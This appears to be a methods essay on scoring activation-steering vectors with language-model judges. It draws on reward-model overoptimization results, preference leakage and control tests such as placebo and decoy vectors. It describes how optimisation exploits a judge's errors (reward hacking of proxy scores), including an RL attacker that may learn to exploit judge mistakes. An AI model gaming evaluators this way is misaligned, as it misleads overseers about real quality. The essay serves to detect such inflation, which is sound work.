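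A similar reversal occurred with images. *GLIDE* (2021) compares two ways of making an image generator follow a caption. One uses CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, to guide the image as it forms. The other, classifier-free guidance, uses no separate scoring network. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more, but the researchers suspected that it was producing images that CLIP scored too highly. They asked people to compare the images and converted the answers to Elo ratings, as in chess. For matching the caption, unguided images scored −106.2, CLIP guidance 29.3 and classifier-free guidance 110.9. CLIP guidance therefore did improve the match, but the CLIP score ranked it above a method that people thought was better.

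### When more optimisation makes the result worse

The largest systematic measurement of this effect comes from reward models, networks trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Developers use them to train chatbots. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a chatbot can optimise such a score before its real quality falls. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores.

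The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of responses has moved from that of the original model. They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In reinforcement learning, the model's parameters change to favour responses with a high proxy reward. The gold reward followed

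$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy. $\alpha$ determines how fast the gold reward rises at the start, and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and proxies trained on more comparisons also gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold preferences barely better than chance.

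Gao and colleagues discuss four effects named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Two of them, regressional and extremal Goodhart, help to explain $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Under their assumptions, of each unit gained in proxy reward, the share that is real is on average

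$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

This makes the proxy too optimistic, but the gold reward still rises with it. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy learned from, and the link between the two scores weakens. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They think extremal Goodhart is the main reason the gold reward fell. The move from strength 3 to strength 4 in the five-strength example is similar, since the error rises by 0.13 while the true closeness falls by 0.10.

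The gold model is a stand-in for people, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may resemble one another too much for the results to apply directly to people. Later work has found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies training methods that have no separate reward model and uses GPT-4's preferences as the stand-in for real quality. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so removing one known error does not guarantee that optimisation won't exploit another. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the stage at which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the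 true one.

Researchers now also train systems against language-model judges. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), an attacking system is trained by reinforcement learning to remove a concept from a steered model's replies. A small local judge provides the training rewards, and a larger model, gpt-5.6-luna, provides every reported score. This keeps mistakes that only the small judge makes from improving the attacker's reported results. But the researchers had fine-tuned the small judge on the larger model's ratings, so it may have learned some of the larger model's mistakes as well. If so, the attacker could learn to exploit those shared mistakes in training, and they would still improve its reported results.

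### Why one steering strength leaves less room

These results apply less strongly to a strength sweep, which picks one number for all prompts. Reinforcement learning adjusts a whole network, and best-of-$n$ picks a separate winner for every prompt. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 1.7 for 14. If 14 sets of 40 texts all came from the same model, choosing the best whole set would also give a divergence of 1.7, or about 0.04 per text, so by this measure the sweep applies almost no optimisation.

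Other results from *Mix and Match* also suggest that a system has less room to exploit the classifier's mistakes when it has less freedom to change the text. When Mireshghallah and colleagues limited their system to light edits of existing reviews, changing fewer than three words on average, its output scored 97.5% with the guiding classifier and 90.0% with the outside one. That 7.5-point gap is only about three points wider than the gaps for two rival systems that the classifier had not guided. The gaps in free generation were much larger, but the tasks differ, so the comparison is rough.

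However, the 14 sets in a sweep do not come from the same model. Each strength moves the text a different distance from ordinary prose, and the calculation accounts only for choosing among the sets. At high strengths, the vector can produce text unlike anything on which the judge is reliable. The experimenter can then find an error without searching hard, because increasing the strength leads directly to exaggerated text. Tuning only the strength does rule out exploiting errors unrelated to what the vector changes. For example, if the judge overrates Latin quotations and the vector does nothing to produce them, no strength will exploit that error.

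A short sweep over moderate strengths is probably a minor risk, as long as someone reads the text at the chosen strength and the next lower one. The risk is greater if the judge's score keeps rising until the text breaks down.

### Many candidates and trained vectors

An experimenter who also varies the layer, the comparison texts and the method of computing the vector is no longer searching along one path. Suppose that across these candidates, true closeness and the judge's error vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. By the formula for regressional Goodhart, half of any gain from selection is then error. The best of 14 candidates scores about 0.12 above the average, of which 0.06 is error. The best of 336 scores about 0.21 above it, of which 0.10 is error. The wider search still helps, because true closeness also rises, from 0.06 to 0.10 above the average. But unlike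 selection optimism, the 0.10 of error doesn't shrink with more prompts. If some candidates have unusually large errors, a wide search will tend to find them and can then make the result worse.

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, the judge's score also guides the search. The researchers checked several hundred ratings by hand and found that the judge largely agreed with human preference. Such a check is most informative on the winning candidates, because errors that are rare in ordinary responses may be common in the winners.

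Training the vector directly on the evaluator's score gives it much more freedom. In Qwen3-4B, the optimiser can then adjust 2,560 numbers instead of one, and the gradient shows it how to change each of them to raise the score. In the linear setting, let the evaluator's direction be $w = u + e$, where $u$ is the true direction with length 1 and $e$ is a systematic error at right angles to it with length $\epsilon$. Among vectors of a fixed length, the one that raises the score fastest points along $w$. Only a share

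$$\frac{1}{1 + \epsilon^2}$$

of the rise in its score is then real. If the error is as long as the true direction, the share is half. A mean-difference vector from separate texts contains $e$ only if the texts happen to contain it, and tuning its strength can't add any. Training puts $e$ into the vector even when the exemplars have no trace of it.

Gradient search over text can satisfy an evaluator with garbled output. The system of Kumar and colleagues starts from random words and adjusts every token's embedding to satisfy a fluency model and a classifier, replacing each embedding with that of the nearest real word after each step. In preliminary experiments without this replacement, most of the solutions that satisfied the models well were garbled. A steering vector has less freedom, because the same numbers have to work at every position and on every prompt, and the model still generates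 the text. Training a vector should therefore exploit the evaluator's mistakes more than a strength sweep does and less than an unrestricted search over text, though these results don't show by how much.

One remedy is to improve the evaluator during the optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers split the same distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds of reinforcement learning and train a new proxy on fresh preferences before each round, the final gold reward rises by $\beta d \log k$. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across rounds, and the retraining addresses only the part of the problem that $\beta$ describes. For the letters, the equivalent would be to stop after a short search, have people who know her writing rate the winning texts, and correct the judge before searching further. Each round reduces those readers' independence, because once their ratings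 have shaped the judge, the search is optimising against their mistakes too.

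## Choosing an evaluator that is independent of the steering vector

A second evaluator exposes an inflated score only if it does not repeat the errors that the steering vector or the chosen strength already exploits. Those errors are hard to observe directly when nobody can describe the target. But the experimenter can check which steps of the work used the evaluator or one closely related to it, since each of those steps could have introduced the evaluator's errors into the vector.

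### Six questions to ask about an evaluator

| Question | What the evaluator and the vector may share if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Did it see the exemplars in the build set? | Accidents of those exemplars, such as complaints about the post |
| Did it filter or label the texts used for building? | Its own idea of the target, right or wrong |
| Did it, or a model of the same family, write any of those texts? | Habits of phrasing, format and interpretation |
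| Did it choose the strength or another setting? | Errors that vary from setting to setting |
| Do its instructions come from the same source as the build texts? | Mistakes in the description of the target |
| Does it share training data or habits with an evaluator that earns a yes above? | Whatever part of the error the two have in common |

The experimenter's own records answer the first five. The sixth is harder, because developers rarely disclose what they trained a model on.

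In the letters example, the answer to the first and fourth questions is yes for the judge in the lazy procedure. In AXBENCH, the same model wrote the examples of each concept and judged the steered text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* gives these tasks to different models, with DeepSeek-V3.2 writing 72 contrastive pairs for each concept and GPT-4o-mini judging the results. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings also help to choose the steering strength at which the paper tests how well each method generalises, so a link remains between the judge and the steering it scores.

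An evaluator can get six answers of "no" and still not be useful. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models toward personas such as "evil" and "humorous". As they raised the strength, the text deteriorated badly, yet scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed within 0.5% for every persona except one that fabricates information. MMLU had played no part in building the vectors, so it was independent of them, but it didn't detect the damage. An evaluator for the letters has to be both independent and able to recognise the writer, which usually means showing it some of her letters.

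### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned "student" models on text from larger models and then had the larger models judge the students. They measured preference leakage, which they define as the inflation of a judge's scores for a student because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. The judge and the model that wrote the data can be the same, one can inherit from the other through training, or both can belong to one family.

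They gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each student, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each of the three models' answers. They started from versions of the students without instruction training, because that training might already have included text from other language models. The judges compared pairs of students on two benchmarks of 500 and 805 questions.

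Let $W_{AB}$ be the share of comparisons that the student trained on model A's text wins when model B is the judge. The leakage score for a pair of models simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA}-W_{AB}}{W_{AA}+W_{AB}}+\frac{W_{BB}-W_{BA}}{W_{BB}+W_{BA}}\right).$$

It is positive when, on average, the judges rate their own students higher than the other judge does. The table gives the average scores for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The last column converts them to win rates for a student that wins half its comparisons on average.

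| Relation between judge and writer | Leakage score | A student's wins under its own judge and under the other |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% and 38% |
| Writer trained on the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% | 60–61% and 39–40% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% | 54% and 46% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 51% and 49% |

Leakage therefore falls as the relation becomes more distant. The last row may exaggerate this effect because its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are older and weaker models that may have been worse at picking up the relevant habits.

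A judge from another company may still share the first judge's preferences. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the leakage score was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. These near-zero scores could mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that both favour the same things, since two judges with identical preferences would produce identical win rates and a score of exactly zero. The scores therefore don't establish that Llama is a good outside check on GPT-4o.

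When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and the score for Llama and Gemini fell from 18.8% to 14.6%. So a good part of the leakage came from style, which is what an experimenter working with letters is trying to change. The judges were about as bad as random guessing at recognising their own students' answers, although a small trained classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge whether a text looks familiar therefore doesn't show whether the judge is independent.

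None of these experiments used steering, so the numbers do not carry over to it directly. Fine-tuning gave the 23.6%, while training on the larger models' preferences between pairs of answers gave 5.2%, and putting four of their answers in the prompt without any training gave −2.7%. A vector that averages a few dozen texts is a much smaller intervention than fine-tuning on 30,000 answers, so it probably leaks less.

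### When people wrote the exemplars

Letters written by a person contain no model's habits, so preference leakage cannot come from the exemplars themselves. It can come from the comparison texts paired with them, which Popp and colleagues and Tran and colleagues both generate with the steered model. A vector built from these pairs points away from that model's habits. If a related judge favors text with those habits, leakage will lower the steered text's score.

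When a model writes both sides of each pair, the habits common to both sides cancel in the mean difference, but the model's interpretation of the target remains. Suppose a model asked for "evil" text always writes theatrical villains. The vector will then produce theatrical villains, and a judge from the same model family may score them as evil even though a human reader would find them silly.

The judge and the steered model may also come from the same model family, as when one Qwen model judges another. The judge may then overrate all of the steered model's text, with or without steering. Subtracting the unsteered score removes most of this error.

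### A judge that filters the building texts

A judge's errors can enter the vector even when people wrote the letters, if the judge decides which letters to use. Suppose the experimenter asks the judge to discard letters that seem untypical of the writer, and the judge wrongly treats long sentences as typical of her. It discards her brisk notes, so the remaining letters have longer sentences than she usually wrote. The vector encodes the longer sentences, and the same judge later rewards them. The same circularity arises when a model writes several candidate texts and the judge keeps the clearest ones.

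A stricter filter selects more strongly for the judge's error. Suppose true typicality and the judge's error vary independently from text to text, and the error's standard deviation is half that of true typicality. By the formula for regressional Goodhart, error then makes up a fifth of any rise in the average score. Keeping only the higher-scoring half of the texts raises their average score by 0.80 standard deviations and the judge's average error by about 0.36 of its own standard deviation. Discarding only the lowest-scoring tenth raises them by about 0.20 and 0.09. Using more texts makes the vector less noisy but does not reduce this shift in error.

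Testing on held-out letters and new prompts does not remove this coupling if the same judge does the scoring. The simplest fix is not to filter, or to filter by a rule fixed in advance, such as leaving out notes of under 50 words. An experimenter who has already filtered with a judge can report how many texts it discarded, build a second vector from all the texts, including the discarded ones, and have a judge that took no part in the filtering score the output of both vectors. If the filtered vector's lead is much larger under the filtering judge than under the independent one, the filtering judge's errors have probably affected the vector.

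### Changing one part of the evaluator

Changing only part of the evaluator can provide a second opinion, but its value depends on where the evaluator's errors come from. They can come from the wording of the instructions, the way the judge uses its scale, the judge's underlying model, or the exemplars the judge has seen.

Giving the same judge a new prompt changes only the wording of its instructions. Li and colleagues used comparisons labelled by people to measure how much more often the judge wrongly favoured a student of GPT-4 than it wrongly favoured the student's opponent. The difference was 17.8 at first and 18.3 after they tried to correct it through the prompt. Adjusting the judgments with a separate held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

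Having a judge compare pairs of responses instead of scoring each one changes the evaluation method but keeps the same evaluator. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered models toward honesty and compassion while a system prompt told them to be dishonest or dismissive. The judge, GPT-oss-120B, scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They then chose the layer and strength with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90% of the coherence the model had under a benign prompt. As a check, they had the same judge compare pairs of responses in a tournament among five strengths and two unsteered baselines. The resulting Elo ratings confirmed the order of the strengths.

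Ranking pairs removes some errors. A judge that gives almost every text 80 out of 100 may still be able to pick the better of two. But if it overrates long, apologetic confessions, it will probably choose them in pairs too. The agreement between the scores and the pairwise rankings is good evidence that the judge is consistent and that the order was not an artefact of the scale, but weak evidence that its rankings are correct.

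Herbster and colleagues also ran two checks that did not involve the judge. One used sentence embeddings to measure how similar the steered responses were to those the model gave under the benign prompt. The other measured how well the unsteered model predicted the steered text under that prompt. Both checks still use the model's behaviour under a benign prompt as the standard, and the positive side of the build set consists of the same kind of responses to other scenarios, so the checks resemble held-out letters from the same edition. Honesty also has outside benchmarks, and the steered model scored higher on one of them, MASK, but there is no such benchmark for a private letter-writer.

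Suppose instead that the experimenter uses a judge from another company but shows it the same letters. This removes the tendencies specific to the first model, but the postal strike is still a problem because any capable judge can find the complaints in those letters.

A classifier with a different architecture can still learn the same accidental patterns if it is trained on the same letters. It helps to use an evaluator that cannot use those patterns. A classifier that counts only common words such as "but", "which" and "upon" has no access to the subject of a letter, so complaints about the post can barely affect its result. It will also miss her jokes, so it is better as a check on one part of her style than as the main score.

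In authorship work, the natural way to apply this check is to tune with one style embedding and score with another. Tran and colleagues come close to this, since StyleCAV influenced which aspects of style they steered and LUAR did not. Steering clearly outperformed the description-based methods on StyleCAV, but its lead on LUAR was tiny. Part of the difference may come from what the two embeddings measure, but quoting only the StyleCAV result would mean relying on an evaluator that influenced the method's design.

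### Human experts and outside judges in steering papers

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out to test for "evaluation circularity". They steered models toward ten personality traits, such as outgoing and solitary, with GPT-4.1-mini as the main judge. They also used that judge's scores to choose which of five layers to steer. The best layer averaged 71.4 out of 100 and the second best 56.9, so chance probably didn't decide the choice, but the judge's errors could have influenced it.

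The test used 200 responses, generated by answering five questions for each trait at strengths of −1, 0, 1 and 2. Three human experts, GPT-4.1-mini and an outside judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated every response from 1 to 5 without seeing the strength or one another's ratings. Across the 20 responses for each trait, the correlation with the experts' average rating ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.87 to 0.94 for Claude. Each model's ratings averaged 3.28 overall, and the experts' ratings averaged 3.29.

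This is strong evidence that the judges can recognise these traits, and few steering papers appear to check this so directly. However, the outside judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is not fully independent of the vectors, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the same family, wrote the system prompts that produced the two sides of each contrast. The connection is weak, since the steered model wrote the responses itself. The experts also used the same written rubric as the judges, so their ratings would not reveal a mistake in the rubric. If the steering target were a letter-writer's style, there would be no rubric to share, and the experts would have to learn her style from letters.

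### Why a high correlation can hide a bias at the chosen strength

The bigger limitation is that the 20 responses for each trait cover four steering strengths, and the traits usually change a great deal over that range. For example, GPT-4.1-mini's scores for "careless" went from 0.7 to 96.2 out of 100. Any judge that can tell a strongly steered response from a suppressed one will correlate well with human readers, even if it is badly wrong at the strength the experimenter chooses.

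These averages are invented, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Strength | Readers | Judge | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.2 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.4 | +0.9 |

The judge's and readers' ratings correlate at 0.93, and both average 2.75. But the judge rates strength 4 far above strength 3, while readers see no difference between them. The judge also overstates the result at strength 4 by nearly a full point.

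Nothing in the *PERSONA* results suggests an error this large, but the correlation and the overall averages could not have ruled one out. Averaging Feng and colleagues' ratings separately at each strength could provide a better test, since pooling the ten traits would give 50 responses per strength.

In another check, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the held-out questions from 0 to 100, and scores were reported separately for each strength. The three judges never differed by more than 3.4 points on any trait at any strength. An error peculiar to one judge is therefore unlikely to have inflated the score for a particular setting, though all three could still make the same error.

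### Errors that two judges share

Agreement between judges cannot separate shared accuracy from shared error. Write the scores of two judges and a human reader for the same text as

$$A = T + C + a, \qquad B = T + C + b, \qquad H = T + h,$$

where $T$ is the true closeness, $C$ is an error common to both judges, and $a$, $b$ and $h$ are separate errors. If all these parts vary independently, then

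$$\operatorname{Cov}(A,B) = \operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(C), \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(A,H) = \operatorname{Var}(T).$$

Two judges' scores could correlate at 0.8 because 80% of the variance in each is truth and the rest is private noise, or because 40% is truth and 40% is error the judges share. A modest number of human ratings on the same texts can separate these cases, but a third or fourth judge cannot. If the human raters don't share the judges' error, subtracting the judge–human covariance from the judge–judge covariance gives an estimate of $\operatorname{Var}(C)$, the variance of the shared error.

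An error that is the same for every text doesn't affect covariances, but it directly inflates the final score, so the experimenter also has to compare the judges' and readers' average scores at the chosen strength. The readers' errors must also be independent of the judges' errors. If the readers learned the style from the same letters as the judges, some of the shared error will also be in $H$, and the estimate will be too low.

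Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, compared three judges from different companies: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Over all methods together, it was 0.81. For individual methods on Gemma 2 2B, it was lower in every case but one:

| Method | Agreement among the three judges |
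|---|---|
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.83 |
| Mean-difference steering | 0.71 |
| Prompting | 0.65 |
| Steering along the main direction of variation | 0.54 |
| DPO (training on preferences) | 0.33 |

Pooling the methods, much like pooling the strengths, mixes obvious successes with obvious failures, on which any sensible judges agree. Jafari and colleagues suggest that the judges agree less on DPO because its outputs convey the concepts more subtly. If so, agreement about one person's letter-writing might be nearer the bottom of this table than the top.

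One postgraduate student also rated 50 outputs using the same prompt as GPT-4o-mini. With 50 outputs, a measured correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.67 to 0.88. A single rater also can't show how much readers disagree.

### Rankings need less than scores

An evaluator's errors matter less when comparing methods than when measuring a single method, because an error that is the same for every method does not change their order. The same is true when choosing a steering strength. Two judges that agree on an order of methods could both be wrong, but only if both overrate the same method by enough to reverse the order.

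In *ORBIT*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-scored all the responses from one model on one benchmark that GPT-4o-Mini had already scored. The two judges' coherence scores correlated at 0.860, and their target scores correlated somewhat less. When the task was to steer two or three traits at once, both judges ranked the paper's own method first, then mean-difference steering, then a method guided by a trained classifier, and the unsteered model last. With a single trait, the top two methods changed places. The second judge supports the claim about several traits but leaves open which method is better for a single trait, the case that resembles steering toward a single writer.

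The judges in *MetaSteer* also ranked the methods consistently, although they used their scales differently. But one judge was more lenient than the others, particularly toward DPO and prompting. An error that favours particular methods doesn't cancel out when the methods are compared, so it could reverse a narrow lead.

Scores can also rank systems correctly but badly exaggerate the margin between them, as happened when Mireshghallah and colleagues scored their system with the classifier that had guided it. A second judge and a wide margin can be enough to support the claim that one vector works better than another, but claiming that the output closely resembles the writer's own text requires a score that is accurate in absolute terms.

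### What the options cost

For the letters, the options are as follows, roughly in order of cost:

| Evaluator for the final score | Extra work | Dependence it removes | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same judge, new prompt | One more run | Errors due to the wording | The model's habits, its letters and its part in tuning |
| Same judge, ranking pairs | Ten comparisons per prompt for five strengths | Errors in using the scale | The same |
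| Judge from another family, same letters | One more run | Habits peculiar to the first judge | Accidents of the letters, and habits common to both judges |
| Judge from another family, final letters | One more run and 15 letters held back | Also accidents peculiar to the earlier letters | Features that all the letters share, and habits common to both judges |
| Classifier or embedding trained on other texts, with the final letters as references | Training, unless a public one exists | Most habits peculiar to language-model judges | Features that all the letters share, and topic counted as style |
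| Readers shown the final letters | Several hours of reading | Most errors common to models | Features that all the letters share, and the readers' own tastes |
| Readers who already know her writing | Finding them | Also much of the reliance on the sample | Their memories and tastes |

A judge from another model family that sees only the final letters offers the most benefit for the effort, because using one takes hardly more work than running the first judge again. The judge should not come from a family that wrote any of the comparison texts, and the experimenter should choose it before seeing its scores. Trying five outside judges and reporting the most favourable result would reintroduce selection optimism.

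Because human readers are expensive, the experimenter should have them rate only the answers to the 20 scoring prompts at the chosen strength and at the next lower one. Spreading their ratings over the whole range of strengths produces a high correlation with the judge's scores but leaves few ratings near the chosen strength. With three readers, this makes 120 readings, or six hours at three minutes each. If the gap between the judge's score and the readers' average varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap over 20 texts has a standard error of 0.07. That is small enough to detect an error of 0.25, like the one at strength 4 in the earlier invented example, but not one of 0.05.

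Readers who see only a few letters can be misled by the same chance details that mislead a judge. This happened to Tran and colleagues' annotators, who saw the exemplar used to build the vector. The most useful reader is someone who knew the writer's letters before the experiment, such as a relative or an editor. They can recognise that she complained about the post for only one winter, even if all the letters available to the experimenter date from that winter.

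## Control tests that show whether a score is still circular

Splitting the letters and using an outside judge removes only the circularity the experimenter anticipated. Five control tests can reveal some of the rest. The first should check whether the judge can recognise the writer, because if it can't, its scores are not evidence about an imitation of her.

### Real letters under the same judge

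Before scoring any steered text, the experimenter should have the judge score letters the writer really wrote. The judge sees two of the three correspondences held back for the final score and rates the five letters in the third. This is repeated with each correspondence as the one rated, until the judge has rated all 15 letters. The judge also rates matched comparison letters by other people. If the writer's letters don't score clearly higher than those, the experimenter needs a different judge.

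The real letters also show what a full hit would score, so the experimenter can report how far steering got:

$$\text{share of the distance} = \frac{\text{steered} - \text{unsteered}}{\text{real letters} - \text{unsteered}}$$

By this measure, the better kind of vector in Popp and colleagues' experiment covered about 18% of the distance, if the real abstracts they scored are comparable with the steered ones.

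Steered text that outscores her real letters is also a bad sign. It has probably exaggerated something the judge rewards, such as her dashes.

The judge may have passed this test by recognising her from mentions of the postal strike or from the editor's semicolons. Her letters also weren't answers to the scoring prompts, so their score is only a rough upper limit.

### Shared and disjoint references

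Next, the judge scores the same steered texts twice, once with sample letters from the build set and once with the same number of final letters. The build letters may simply be easier to match, so the judge does the same for the unsteered texts. The estimate of leakage is

$$(\text{steered}_{\text{shared}} - \text{steered}_{\text{disjoint}}) - (\text{unsteered}_{\text{shared}} - \text{unsteered}_{\text{disjoint}}).$$

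A clearly positive value means that the vector has captured incidental features of the build letters and that the judge gives higher scores for them. The value is worth reporting even if the main score uses disjoint letters, because it shows how much the split mattered.

This correction fails if the build letters happen to be more typical of her, since they would then suit any good imitation better. To deal with that, the experimenter can divide the six build correspondences into halves A and B and build a vector from each. The judge scores the outputs of both vectors against letters from both halves. With $S_{AB}$ for the score of vector A against letters from half B, the leakage is

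$$\frac{1}{2}\left[(S_{AA} - S_{AB}) + (S_{BB} - S_{BA})\right].$$

If the letters in half A are more typical, $S_{AA}$ and $S_{BA}$ rise equally, so the effect cancels. The effect of a better vector from one half also cancels. Each vector now comes from only 15 letters and is noisier than the real one, so this version probably overstates the leakage.

Neither version can detect a feature that every letter has, such as the editor's semicolons.

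### Repeated phrases and subjects

The experimenter should then count how many runs of, for example, five or more words the outputs share with the build letters. The count means little without two baselines. Unsteered outputs show how much overlap the prompts produce, and the writer's held-out letters show how often she repeats herself, as the Amazon reviewers did in the study by Gupta and Ishihara. It suggests a problem if the steered outputs overlap with the build letters more than her held-out letters do.

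Subjects need to be counted separately from copied phrases, because a steering vector can bring up a subject without copying a phrase. A reader lists the people, places and topics that recur in the build letters, then marks each output that mentions one of them when the prompt didn't call for it. If nine of 20 outputs complain about the post and only one of her 15 held-out letters does, the vector is adding the strike as a subject. The experimenter can then delete the complaints and have the judge score the texts again. The fall in score estimates how much the complaints contributed, although deleting them may also lower the score by making a letter read less naturally.

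The same check should include length. Tran and colleagues report the ratio of output length to source length, the average size of the change, and the share of outputs more than 10% longer than the source.

These counts find only what the experimenter looks for, and they miss habits such as sentence rhythm.

### Decoy writers

For the fourth control, the experimenter replaces the judge's sample letters with another writer's letters on the same subjects. These decoys should match her letters in as many accidental features as possible, including period, genre and editor. The judge then scores the steered and unsteered outputs against the decoys. If steering raises the score nearly as much against the decoys as against her letters, most of the gain is not specific to her.

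Some gain against the decoys is legitimate, because two people who wrote in the same decade resemble each other. Scoring her real letters against the decoys shows how much gain to expect. If the letters score only slightly above unsteered text, a good imitation should too. Using several decoy writers also reduces the effect of any one who happens to write like her.

The closest published test uses a rival vector as well as rival references. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) steered three models toward Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, or utilitarian ethics, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They built each vector by contrasting an instruction to apply the framework with a neutral instruction. A judge rated every response for both frameworks on a scale from 0 to 1. Xu and Sun subtracted the target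 framework's score under the rival vector from its score under its own vector, and set 1/12 as the smallest useful difference.

Prompting for a framework widened the gap between the two scores by 0.75 to 1 in the intended direction. But the two vectors moved both scores in nearly the same way, and in the main experiment none of the six configurations tested in each model widened the gap by as much as 1/12. At the highest strength, between a twentieth and a third of the paired responses were identical. Most of each vector represented a general request to apply some ethical framework, and the part that distinguished the two frameworks made up only 5 to 8% of its squared length.

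The method can detect a real difference, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone passed the same test at a higher strength. The main ethical test used only eight situations, but 24 more gave the same result for the study's main vectors. The two judges agreed only weakly on the Kantian scores, but both sets of scores led to the same conclusions about the vectors.

A letter-writer's vector could fail in the same way by making the model sound like any correspondent of her time. The full test uses a second vector, built for the decoy writer. Each vector should score higher than the other on its own writer's letters. A decoy can only reveal incidental features that its letters share with hers, so a decoy from a different edition would not show that the score depends on her edition's semicolons.

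### Placebo vectors and the strength search

The last control shows what the whole procedure would produce from a vector that contains no information about the writer. The simplest placebo is a random direction, but random directions do have effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. More worryingly, several of the vectors that *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) selected for reading chest X-rays did not clearly separate from 20 random vectors at the same layer and scale.

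Another placebo is a direction computed from shuffled labels. For each contrastive pair, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the exemplar and its comparison text, then computes the mean difference as usual. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a random direction with typical geometry shows whether any such direction has the effect, while shuffled labels show whether the fitting procedure alone produces it. The paper calls the second test stricter.

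Experimenters often run placebos only at the strength they chose for the real vector. That makes the placebos too easy to beat, because the real vector had 14 chances to get a high score from the judge and each placebo has one. The chosen strength may also be far too weak for a placebo to have any effect, or so strong that the placebo ruins the text. For example, in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions rarely steered successfully under the standard method. They did much better when the strength was set for each context, though still worse on average than the learned directions.

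Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, measured the same error in simulated health studies with no real effect. Each study chose the best of eight prediction methods, then tested the winner by shuffling the participants' labels. A correct test at the 5% level should find an effect in about 5% of such studies. The test found an effect in 24% of studies when the shuffled runs used only the winning method, and in 4% when every shuffled run repeated the choice among all eight. Each percentage comes from only 25 to 30 studies, so the values are uncertain, but selection optimism would produce a gap of this kind.

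A placebo must therefore repeat every choice that used the score. For *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), that would mean testing up to five strengths at each of two layers, then 11 finely spaced strengths around the best one. For the letters, each placebo needs 280 tuning texts and 20 scoring texts, so 19 placebos need 5,700 texts, which is practical with a small model. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity* (2026) did the equivalent for brain scans, rerunning the entire analysis, including the tuning, for each of 200 shuffles.

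Fixed-strength placebos are less of a problem when luck can do little to raise the score. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared mean-difference vectors with placebos at 109 chosen settings, without retuning the strengths to maximise the placebos' gains. The real vectors raised the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, and the placebos raised it by almost nothing. The real vectors' gain was nearly the same (0.125) on the data used for selection, so selection optimism can't explain their advantage over the placebos.

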